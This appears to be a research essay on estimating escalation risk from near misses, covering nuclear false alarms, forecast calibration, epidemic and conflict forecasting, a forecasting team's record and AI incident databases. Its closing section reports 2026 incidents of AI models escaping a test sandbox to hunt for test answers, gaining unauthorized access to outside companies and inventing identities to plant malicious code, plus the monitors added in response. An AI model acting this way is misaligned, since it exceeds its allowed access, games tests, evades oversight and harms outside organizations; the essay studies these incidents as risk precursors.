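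On December 4 an American F-16 crashed in the strait, and the pilot ejected and survived. The US military's preliminary finding is that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. The crash followed Iranian drone and missile launches, so the US could easily have blamed Iran and quickly retaliated for an attack that, if that finding is right, Iran did not carry out.

Both conflicts began with violence between old rivals, and the escalation rates for such crises would have justified alarm in each case. But no one could have used those rates to predict which one would stop after four days. Several groups published forecasts for the Iran war.

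### Nuclear false alarms

Mistaken reports of attack are most dangerous when the response would be nuclear. There have been many such false alarms, and none has led to a nuclear launch, so the observed rate of escalation is zero.

In October 1980, Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported on 18 months of false alarms in the American missile warning system. Staff dismissed 3,703 as routine. Another 147 were serious enough for officers to confer about a possible threat, and four of those, or about 1 in 960 of all the alarms, led to orders raising the readiness of bomber crews and missile units. One of the four occurred on November 9, 1979, when a training program simulating a Soviet attack appeared on live warning screens.

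Most lists include only the alarms and accidents that seem to have come closest. Alan Phillips published a list of 20 in 1998, and Chatham House, a British research institute, examined 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 in its 2014 report *Too Close for Comfort*. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses archives to study how American safeguards failed. The best-known cases include these:

- On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signaling charges near a Soviet submarine. Its captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer aboard, Vasily Arkhipov, is credited with preventing it.
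- On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had fooled the sensors.
- On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket, a Black Brant, for a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Iakhnis and James count this as a near crisis.

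### From close calls to a yearly probability

The simplest estimate uses only the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. By the 3/*n* rule, the yearly chance of one could be as high as 3.9%. The less cautious formula by Quigley and colleagues gives 0.5%.

Martin Hellman, an engineer known for work on cryptography, broke the problem into steps in 2008. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the one over Cuba, and one of them did. That gives 0.06 × 1/3, or 2% a year, for a crisis of that kind. Hellman then guessed that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon with a probability between 10% and 50%, and that this use would lead to full-scale war with a probability in the same range:

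lowest estimate = 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% a year

highest estimate = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year

The high end of Hellman's range is 25 times the low end, and the entire difference comes from the two steps for which there is no data. The calculation also leaves out false alarms in calm times and every route to war other than a Cuba-style crisis.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes, tried to fill the gap with rates from industry in *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*. Turchin cites safety research that found 50 to 100 near misses per accident, along with other ratios of 300, 600 and 3,000. Turchin uses 1 in 100 because, if the ratio varies between kinds of danger, those most likely to end in disaster will account for most of the risk. Turchin counts several dozen close calls in the Cold War and assumes about one a year in the present, including outbreaks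 such as Ebola. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe would be 39% within 50 years and 63% within 100, which fits Turchin's conclusion that one could happen in that period.

Turchin also thinks that only about one nuclear close call in ten is publicly known. The total number matters a great deal for judging how lucky the world has been, because each additional close call lowers the chance of surviving them all.

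| Close calls so far | If 1 in 100 leads to war | If 1 in 3,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (the Chatham House cases) | 88% | 99.6% |
| 50 (several dozen) | 61% | 98% |
| 500 (if 90% are secret) | 0.7% | 85% |

Turchin writes in his summary that the world's survival was improbable, which requires roughly the assumptions in the bottom left cell. Counting only the known cases, survival was more likely than not. Secret incidents are also probably less serious on average than the famous ones, so they shouldn't all be given the same 1 in 100 chance.

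One reader of the post recalculated the risk of nuclear winter over a century, 63% of it spent in a cold war. Assuming one close call a year, with 1 in 100 leading to nuclear winter, the reader got a 63% chance. Assuming one close call a decade and a ratio of 1 in 3,000, the chance was 0.21%. The first figure should be 47%, because the reader reported the expected number of catastrophes (0.63) as a probability, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of more than 200.

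The ratio is the weakest part of the argument. Like the ratios in Heinrich's triangle, it varies widely between industries and doesn't measure how often a near miss turns into a disaster. There is no reason for a factory's ratio to apply to missile warning officers.

### How close is a close call?

Participants and historians disagree widely about single cases. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as large as 1 in 100. Some cases may not have happened as told. Turchin's post commemorates an airman's account of a false launch order on Okinawa in October 1962, but other veterans who served there dispute it.

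Several of the best-known incidents happened within a few days of each other in October 1962, so they were partly one event. An alarm that week was also far more dangerous than the Norwegian rocket was in the calm of 1995. Treating every incident as independent and equally likely to lead to war therefore overstates how much we can learn from the record.

The risk in each case also depended on the safeguards that remained. Petrov could not launch a strike himself. If he had reported an attack, the report would have gone to his superiors, ground radars would within minutes have failed to confirm it, and Soviet leaders would still have had to order a strike. If each of those three checks had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of war was 1 in 1,000. The NRC uses this method to score reactor incidents. But the checks may not have been independent. Soviet leaders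 feared a surprise attack in 1983, and might have discounted the lack of radar confirmation. If one failure made the next two likely, the chance of war would have been much closer to 1 in 10.

### What survivors can't record

Anyone alive to look back will find that no nuclear war has killed everyone, however dangerous the past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this distortion of the historical record an "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

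How much 77 years without nuclear war should reassure you depends on how many people a war would have left alive. Suppose you think we are equally likely to live in a safe world, with a 0.1% yearly chance of nuclear war, or a dangerous one, with a 2% chance. The safe world has a 93% chance of getting through 77 years without a war, and the dangerous one has a 21% chance. If a war would have left as many people to study history as peace did, the clean record should lower your belief in the dangerous world from 50% to 19%. If it would have left half as many, your belief should fall only to 27%. If it would have left nobody, then on this way of reasoning your belief should stay at 50%.

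Some philosophers reject the last step, because anyone who exists can infer that the world survived, which was more likely in the safe world. The disagreement matters less for nuclear war than for an event that would certainly kill everyone, because many people survive in most Cold War scenarios.

Counting how often each safeguard fails avoids most of the survivorship bias, because people survive to record a false alarm whether a radar operator or a general catches it. For example, officers who handled 147 serious alarms in 18 months could record how many got past the first check and how many got past the second.

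## Are short-term forecasts of escalation well calibrated?

A government facing a crisis needs to know how likely that crisis is to escalate, as well as the historical rate. Forecasts for the next few days or months are often well calibrated when similar events are common, as small earthquakes are. They tend to be poorly calibrated when an event starts growing fast, which is when people most need them. For rare catastrophes, almost nobody has made enough forecasts to tell whether they are well calibrated.

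### How to score a forecast

The usual check on calibration is a reliability diagram. An analyst groups past forecasts by stated probability, then plots each group's average forecast against how often the events happened. Well-calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. If events given about a 10% chance happened 20% of the time, their point lies above the diagonal and the forecasts were too low.

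A forecast can be well calibrated without helping a government decide which crises to worry about. Suppose 20 of 100 crises become wars. A forecaster who gives every crisis a 20% chance of war is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. A second forecaster gives 60% to 25 of the crises, of which 15 become wars, and 6.7% to the other 75, of which 5 do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and shows which crises are more likely to become wars.

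The Brier score reflects both qualities. If everyone in a group gets the same stated probability, the score splits into two parts, each averaged over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − observed share)² + average of observed share × (1 − observed share)

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration error, which is zero for both forecasters. The second part is 0.16 for the forecaster who always says 20% and 0.107 for the other. The fairest way to read a Brier score is therefore to compare it with the score of someone who always states the base rate. Here the better forecaster's score is a third lower.

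Scores also depend on when the forecasts were made. On questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had resolved by March 2023, the community's average Brier score was 0.126 over the whole life of each question but 0.092 for the final forecast alone. Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, so the lower score is a poor measure of how much warning the forecasts gave.

The main alternative is the log score, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is again better. A forecaster who gave 3% to an event that then happened scores 3.5, one who gave it 1% scores 4.6, and one who gave it 0% scores infinity.

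### Why rare events are hard to score

Suppose the true chance of escalation is 3%. A forecaster who states *p* can expect a Brier score of:

0.03 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.97 × *p*² = 0.0291 + (*p* − 0.03)²

When the true probability of escalation is 3%, the lowest possible expected Brier score is 0.0291, which a forecaster gets by stating 3%. A forecaster who states 1% understates the expected harm by a factor of three, but their expected score rises only to 0.0295.

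With a gap that small, the worse forecaster can easily get the better score by luck. The table shows which of the two forecasters would have the better score after 100 independent cases, each with a true 3% chance of escalating.

| Cases that escalate | Chance of this happening | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 19% | The one who said 1% |
| 2 | 23% | Neither |
| 3 or more | 58% | The one who said 3% |

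There is a 5% chance that none of the 100 cases escalates, in which case the forecaster with the wrong number looks perfect. The expected advantage of the right number would reach twice its standard error after about 1,200 cases, or about 840 with the log score, which penalizes small probabilities more heavily.

These figures assume independent cases, but outcomes within the same crisis are correlated, so ten correct forecasts about one war should count as closer to one success than to ten. If the 100 forecasts covered ten crises, with ten forecasts each, and in each crisis all ten events happened or none did, the chance of seeing no events would rise from 5% to 74%.

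### Earthquakes

In *Foreshocks and Time-Dependent Earthquake Hazard Assessment in Southern California*, Jones (1985) found that about 6% of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more were followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometers. The chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more was below 1% after one of magnitude 3, and about 6.5% after one of magnitude 5.

The danger per hour also fell roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the first earthquake, a more precise pattern than is known for most other warning signs. Under that rule, the risk between the first hour and the tenth is the same as the risk between the tenth and the hundredth, so most of the five-day risk has passed after one quiet day.

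About half of California's largest earthquakes had foreshocks, according to the US Geological Survey, but a much smaller share of earthquakes are followed by a larger one. After a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, California, on July 4, 2019, seismologist Lucy Jones told reporters that there was about a 1 in 20 chance of a larger one in the next few days. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the next day. This is consistent with her forecast, because a larger earthquake should follow about one in 20 such forecasts.

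The rate is more uncertain for strong earthquakes because there are fewer of them. Jones put the standard error on the 6.5% figure at 2.5 percentage points, so the true chance is plausibly between about 2% and 11%.

### Wars and political crises

*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2022) used two decades of detailed records from Colombia and Indonesia to forecast local violence a year ahead. The models reliably identified places with persistent violence but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations. Both countries have unusually good data, so the models would probably do worse elsewhere.

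A model can earn a good score by forecasting that next month will resemble this one. The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, forecasts conflict up to three years ahead. To test something harder, its organizers asked competing teams to forecast changes in violence in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021, one to six months ahead. *United They Stand* (Vesco et al., 2022) reports that combining the teams' models gave better forecasts than the average single model. That is useful, but a forecast can beat the average model without giving reliable warning of a new war.

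Human forecasters have larger records, but the results for small probabilities conflict. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, many with horizons of several years. Events the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated overall. The analysts' main error was underconfidence, so events they considered unlikely happened less often than they predicted.

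An organization reviewed the analysts' forecasts, while Tetlock's experts answered a researcher's questions with little at stake. The question sets also differed, so we can't tell from the two records how much the review helped.

In a tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast world events, usually months ahead. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 of these forecasts on 199 events and found that some people were consistently better than others, which would be unlikely if success were mostly luck. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, and that forecasters who cited comparable cases to explain their answers were more accurate. So starting from a base rate helps, but the best forecasters also adjusted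 it using what they knew about the case.

Even strong forecasters can make the same mistake. In 2022, superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field gave 8.6%. An AI system reached that level in July 2025. These were three-year forecasts, and one miss is weak evidence about calibration, but both groups had underestimated how fast AI was improving, and that error would affect many other forecasts about AI.

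### Markets and AI forecasters

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 5 cents as a 5% chance. Low prices tend to overstate the chance. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) studied more than 300,000 contracts on the American exchange Kalshi. Buyers of contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, so if fees were small, a 5-cent contract paid out only about 2% of the time.

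Prediction markets can overprice unlikely events partly because betting against them ties up money. On May 7, 2026, a contract on a hantavirus pandemic that year cost 8 cents on the exchange Polymarket, according to a snapshot in Orrery's *Hantavirus pandemic in 2026* (2026). A trader certain there would be no pandemic could buy the opposite contract for about 92 cents but would not collect the dollar until the end of December. If cash earned 4% a year elsewhere, that trader would pay no more than 97.5 cents, so the pandemic contract would tend to stay above 2.5 cents even if everyone knew it was worthless. The rest of the 8 cents could reflect real worry, fees or a shortage of traders.

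AI systems can now produce forecasts far more cheaply than people can. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test that uses questions whose answers aren't yet known, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101 in October 2025. The researchers projected from the trend that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since those scores. As with people, a low average score doesn't show that an AI system's forecasts of rare escalations are calibrated.

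AI systems could help with the sample-size problem because they can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a week. But questions about the same week's news would share many of their causes, so they would provide less evidence about calibration than the same number of independent questions.

### Epidemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, research teams published weekly forecasts that others could check within a month. *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models that forecast deaths in the United States. Two-thirds of the models beat a simple baseline that assumed little change. Forecast errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead.

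Cases are harder to forecast than deaths, which lag weeks behind infections. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the United States* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. Most teams beat the baseline over the full period. But as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the teams' 95% ranges contained the true number less than half the time, when calibrated ranges would have contained it about 95% of the time.

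A forecaster can be well calibrated on average, because most weeks are quiet and resemble the week before, but badly overconfident in the few weeks when an epidemic takes off. Anyone who wants to use a forecast as an alarm should therefore check its record during past escalations separately.

Projections of what would happen without a stronger response are hard to score. In September 2014, CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 reported Ebola cases by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting, if people did not change their behavior and aid did not increase. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. But people did change their behavior and aid did increase, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to the response and how much to a poor model.

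### Early forecasts of the 2026 outbreaks

Forecasters were rightly calm about the hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius. The title of MassCPR's *Hantavirus likely to be fully contained but may take time* (May 13, 2026) gives the view of the epidemiologist Bill Hanage. Two days later, Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026) gave a 2% chance that WHO would declare an international emergency over hantavirus that year, and a 15% chance that the outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers. Five of the site's most accurate forecasters contributed to the report.

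The forecasters reasoned that people with the virus usually infect others only after they develop acute symptoms, which makes quarantine easier. But the virus can take one to eight weeks to cause symptoms, and some people might have slipped through quarantine. As of May 15, Metaculus knew of no infections among non-passengers, and the last new case came ten days later, so the event forecast at 15% almost certainly did not happen.

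The markets put the risk higher. A hantavirus pandemic would almost certainly lead WHO to declare an emergency first, so a pandemic can't be much more likely than an emergency. Yet the market price for a pandemic was 8%, four times the 2% that Metaculus gave a week later for an emergency. The harmless outcome had a 98% chance if the risk was 2% and a 92% chance if it was 8%, so it favors the 2% forecast by only 1.07 to 1.

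Kalshi (2026) also offered a contract on any new pandemic in 2026, which cost 17 cents in May and 19.7 cents a month earlier. The world has had about five pandemics since 1918, or one every 22 years, which gives roughly a 3% chance of a new one in the rest of 2026. The May price was nearly six times that, and no new pandemic had begun by early December.

Forecasters expected the Ebola outbreak in the DRC to escalate much more, because its toll was already high. In early June, Stratfor (2026) wrote that the outbreak would probably last at least several more months, which it did. Stratfor gave no numerical probability, so the forecast can't count toward a calibration record.

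CDC's numerical projections ran to August 22 and depended on the share of patients isolated within two days of their first symptoms and the number of deaths by May 24. CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) describes the results assuming 50 deaths by that date. Avian Flu Diary (2026), a blog that reproduced part of the agency's report, adds the projected deaths.

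| Patients isolated within two days | Projection for August 22 |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 20,000 cases in about two-thirds of simulations |
| 70% | Fewer than 10,000 cases in 94% of simulations, and at least 2,000 deaths in about 10% |

By August 22 the DRC had confirmed 5,514 cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from ESCMID, the European society of infection specialists. The case count fits the 70% scenario well, but that scenario made this many deaths unlikely. Missed cases probably explain part of the mismatch. If the virus killed a third of those infected, as one early estimate assumed, 2,642 deaths would imply about 7,900 infections, and more once you allow for patients who were still ill. The model's figure of 50 deaths in May may also have been too low, since CDC ran it with 100 and 200 as well.

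The projections cannot be scored for calibration because CDC did not say how likely each scenario was. They were still useful because they gave governments reason to think that finding and isolating patients could still work. CDC traced the high chance of a large outbreak mainly to how large it already was when confirmed, and Avian Flu Diary quotes the agency's finding of no evidence that the virus was spreading unusually easily.

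An earlier CDC forecast was easier to check. On October 24, 2025, during an Ebola outbreak in the DRC's Kasai province, CDC judged with moderate confidence that the most likely outcome was fewer than 100 cases (*Scenario assessment*, 2025). There had been 64, and the government declared the outbreak over on December 1. But the 42-day countdown to that declaration must have begun around October 20, so the outbreak had probably stopped spreading before CDC published the forecast. CDC's first assessment, on September 26, would be a fairer test.

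### Sentinel's weekly odds

Sentinel is a small team that tries to spot global catastrophes early. Each week its software scans millions of news items, language models do the first sorting, and human forecasters estimate probabilities for the developments that look most serious. The team publishes the results in a newsletter. Its forecasts usually look weeks to about a year ahead, the range that matters for sorting warning signs by urgency.

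Sentinel told a reader that the published number is the geometric mean of the individual estimates, and that the range beside it runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. For *n* forecasters, the geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of their estimates. It is never higher than the ordinary average, and low estimates pull it down sharply.

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance and another gives it 65%. The ordinary average is 35%, but the geometric mean is √(0.05 × 0.65), or 18%. Their chances that the disaster won't happen are 95% and 35%, and the geometric mean of those is 58%. The two results add up to 76% instead of 100%, so a team that asks whether a disaster will happen gets a lower estimate of the risk than one that asks whether it won't. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), removes the inconsistency and gives 24% here.

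Forecasters on the same team can disagree widely. In late June 2026, Sentinel's team gave a 14% chance that Ukraine would control all of Crimea by the end of the year, with individual estimates from 3% to 75% (*US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire*, 2026). One reader called the range "utterly insane" and recalled overoptimistic forecasts of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive.

There is some evidence that Sentinel's forecasters are good. Sentinel drew its first forecasters from Samotsvety, a forecasting group founded by Nuño Sempere, who is also one of Sentinel's founders. In a funding memo, Sentinel (2024) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that Samotsvety won a tournament run by a Georgetown University research center with a relative Brier score about twice as good as the runner-up's. A relative Brier score compares a forecaster with others on the same questions,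 which is fairer than comparing raw scores but doesn't show whether events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time.

When a reader asked for calibration figures, Sentinel's newsletter linked to a short social media note. The January and June 2026 issues contain no running score, but the team sometimes reports how old forecasts turned out, including ones that look bad in hindsight.

Outsiders can check the outcomes of nine forecasts in the newsletter's issues from August 2025 (Sentinel, 2025), January 2026 (Sentinel, *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East*, 2026) and April 2026 (Sempere, 2026).

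| Forecast event | Published | Probability (lowest to highest) | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza ceasefire of at least a week, starting within 30 days | August 2025 | 17% (12–25%) | No |
| Famine in any part of Gaza by the end of 2025 | August 2025 | 41% (25–50%) | Yes |
| American strike on Iran before April | January 2026 | 66% (50–78%) | Yes |
| Iran's Revolutionary Guards lose power before April | January 2026 | 17% (10–24%) | No |
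| Russia–Ukraine ceasefire on land, at sea and in the air before April | January 2026 | 5.1% (4–7%) | No |
| President Trump invokes the Insurrection Act before March | January 2026 | 30% (5–65%) | No |
| Alex Bores wins a New York congressional primary | January 2026 | 34% (30–37%) | No |
| US–Iran hostilities still going on November 3 | April 2026 | 20% (5–40%) | Yes, on most readings |
| Democrats take the Senate in November | April 2026 | 41% (10–63%) | Yes |

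The Senate result comes from the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The table leaves out questions with disputed or private answers. For example, the team gave a 62% chance that the two sides in Gaza would be "still fighting" at the end of 2025. A ceasefire began that October but Israeli strikes continued, so it is unclear whether they were.

The nine probabilities add up to 2.7 expected events, and four happened. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, four or more would happen about 26% of the time. The result would be more likely if every event had been one and a half times as likely as the team said, so we can't rule out that the forecasts were consistently too low. None of the three events given less than a 20% chance happened, but this is weak evidence of calibration because only 0.4 of them were expected to.

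The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.19, compared with an expected 0.18 if their probabilities were perfectly calibrated. Someone who knew that four of the nine events would happen, and so gave all nine a 44% chance, would have scored 0.25. The team gave an average probability of 42% to the events that happened and 21% to those that did not.

Nine forecasts about six subjects are too few to establish more than that, and a single outcome can noticeably change the average score. If the hostilities with Iran count as over on November 3, the average falls from 0.19 to 0.12.

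Four older forecasts don't change this conclusion. In June 2025 the team gave a 40% chance that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act within two months, according to Sentinel's *Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles* (2025), and in July it gave a 44% chance of a Gaza ceasefire within 30 days. Neither happened. In March 2025 it had given an 18% chance of a famine in Gaza, and it also gave a 90% chance that John Bolton, a former national security adviser, would be convicted. Both happened. The four probabilities add up to 1.9 expected events, and two occurred. Because the newsletter chose which old forecasts to revisit, they are weaker evidence than a complete list would be.

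### Forecasting the Iran war

The January forecast of an American strike is the team's best result in the table. Sentinel noted that the base rate for a strike in any two-month period was low, but aircraft and a carrier were on their way to the region and Trump was talking openly about using them. The team put the probability at 66%, and the attack came on February 28. A forecast near the base rate, such as 5%, would have had a Brier score of 0.90 instead of 0.12.

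Moving away from the base rate was less clearly right for regime change. One forecaster estimated that Iran had changed regimes at a rate of about 3% to 4% a year since the First World War, or about 0.6% for two months. The team gave 17%, nearly 30 times as much. The war killed Iran's supreme leader, but the Revolutionary Guards kept power. The Brier penalty for the 17% forecast was small (0.03), and one outcome can't show whether the forecast was too high.

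By April 20 a ceasefire was nearly two weeks old, and the team gave a 20% chance that hostilities would still be under way on November 3. Sempere writes that the team considered both the Trump administration's desire to avoid a long war and the tendency of Middle Eastern conflicts to drag on once they have lasted a while.

A very simple rule gives almost the same number. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott suggested in 1993 that if you come across something at a random moment in its existence, and it has lasted for a time *a*, the chance that it will last at least *t* longer is:

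*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

On April 20 the war was 51 days old, and November 3 was 197 days away. The rule gives 51 ÷ 248, or 21%, so the team's knowledge of the negotiations added little to a forecast based only on dates. That isn't necessarily a criticism, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

The wording of the question may matter more than the probability. S&P Global's *Geopolitical Risk Brief* (2026) reported that in late May the ceasefire was still officially in place, despite several days of armed exchanges around the Gulf. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether hostilities were ongoing. Sentinel later asked more precise questions. In June, it asked whether the seven-day average number of ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz would exceed 52, half the pre-war level. More than 60 ships passed on June 24, but Sentinel did not count this as meeting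 the threshold because the weekly average was still too low. Iran fired on a ship soon afterwards and traffic fell again.

### A $15 billion cyberattack

In the same April issue, Sempere reports a 14% chance that a cyberattack or cyber campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage by April 20, 2027. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 25%. The forecasters were thinking of AI systems that are good at finding software flaws. They cited three email worms from the early 2000s, Klez, Sobig and Mydoom, as attacks that had caused that much damage.

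Three such attacks in about 25 years is a rate of 12% a year, close to the team's number. But all three came between 2001 and 2004, and damage estimates from that time are rough. No attack is known to have reached $15 billion in the 22 years since, with NotPetya causing about $10 billion in damage. By the 3/*n* rule, 22 years without such an attack is still consistent with a yearly chance of up to 14%, while Quigley and colleagues' less cautious formula gives 1.8%. The team's 14% is therefore at the top of the range consistent with the recent record, and the case for it depends on AI having changed the odds.

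The team also gave a 5% chance of damage above $78 billion. Raising the threshold by a factor of 5.2 cut the probability by a factor of only 2.8, which matches a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.6. Maillart and Sornette estimated an α of 0.7 for stolen records, so the tail of the team's forecast is about as heavy as the data on past breaches suggest.

The team's 14% forecast will receive a Brier penalty of 0.74 if the attack happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. If there is no attack, that will provide almost no evidence about whether 14% was a better forecast than 2%.

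The newsletter could still build up a useful record. The January, April and June issues contain about seven forecasts each, which would be about 350 a year. It takes about 340 independent forecasts to detect that events given a 20% chance actually happen 30% of the time, so a year of issues could test the middle of the range if the questions were varied enough. Detecting that events given a 1% chance actually happen 3% of the time would take more than three years, even if every forecast were about an event that rare. Many of the team's forecasts also update a question it has already asked, so they are not independent.

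## What can be counted from AI incidents so far?

Sentinel's 14% forecast of a $15 billion cyberattack depends on how much AI has changed the odds, which older base rates can't show. People have logged thousands of AI incidents, and none has become a catastrophe. But hardly anyone has tracked what individual incidents led to, so the records contain counts of harm and misbehavior but not the rate at which incidents escalate.

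### What the databases hold

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the organization behind it. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. The organizers chose the word "incident" because "accident" would leave out deliberate harm and "vulnerability" doesn't describe an event.

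Several news stories about one event count as several reports, so there are far fewer incidents than reports. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs another collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software gathers cases from news coverage and separates incidents, in which AI caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Both collections therefore depend heavily on what journalists notice. One person compiled about half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, so its mix of topics may partly reflect that person's choices.

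Companies know about many more AI failures than journalists do, but have reasons not to disclose them. McGregor points out that a firm needs a catalog of its accidents to improve its products, but that the same catalog creates a legal liability problem. The National Academy of Engineering found the same fear of liability in other industries. Deliberate misuse is hard to count because there are so many cases that McGregor describes their number as approaching infinity.

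A third collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, draws on complaints that users of AI agents posted online. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision.) It has 3,607 reports, which a language model sorted by severity:

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
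| Minor: recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant: real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

Nobody has verified these reports. Even if all were true, the 3.4% would not be the chance that a minor incident becomes severe, just as Heinrich's triangle did not give a chance of escalation. The counts of harmless incidents are also probably far too low, because few people post publicly about an agent that did something odd but caused no damage.

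None of these collections records how much people use AI. McGregor illustrates why this matters with self-driving cars. Companies are deploying more of them while each mile gets safer, so the number of crashes could rise or fall. If AI incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate per use would fall by a third. McGregor's group is trying to measure harm and exposure separately, and McGregor says tracking the current level of incidents is possible but "super hard".

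### A forecast of incident counts

In January 2026 a hackathon team used the AI Incident Database to predict that the number of incidents recorded each year would grow 6- to 11-fold by 2030, or 43% to 62% a year over five years. A 6- to 11-fold increase from the 233 incidents of 2024 would mean roughly 1,400 to 2,600 a year.

The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which the expected number of incidents is multiplied by a constant factor each year. Counts began to climb much faster around 2021, so the team fitted separate growth rates before and after that year. The latest year's count is always incomplete because people add incidents weeks or months after they happen, so the team scaled it up using the usual monthly pattern of reporting.

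The method was tested by predicting incidents in 2022 to 2024 from earlier data. The model did not beat a simple extension of the recent average in every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The errors from this test were then used to set the width of the forecast ranges, so the ranges fit those three years by design. Their calibration can only be checked against later years.

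The forecast could be accurate without helping anyone judge the risk of escalation, because it predicts recorded incidents, which can increase with press interest as well as with harm. The database also mostly collects events that had already done harm, so it is more like a list of crashes than the list of close encounters near Washington's airport.

### Incidents that resemble precursors

Some incidents from 2026 are closer to what the NRC would call a precursor, because an AI system got past one or more of the safeguards around it.

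In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them broke out of the sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The programmer Willison (2026) writes that they were looking for the answers to the test. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that they also hacked four other organizations.

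The news led Anthropic to search the logs of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six runs, in three separate incidents, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. The earliest, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. As in aviation, nobody searched the records for milder incidents until a worse one had happened. The models had internet access because Anthropic had given it to them by mistake, not because they had escaped from a sandbox, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

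Six of the 141,006 runs ended in an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate among runs with an open internet connection matters more for safety. If only 1% of the runs had internet access, that rate would be about 1 in 235.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later disclosed 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet across 122 test runs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, about one for every six runs. Digital Trends reports that 17 of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project. One run can include several such actions, so AISI's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

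OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing some training for two weeks in August and adding automated monitors. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so up to an hour can pass between detection and a halt.

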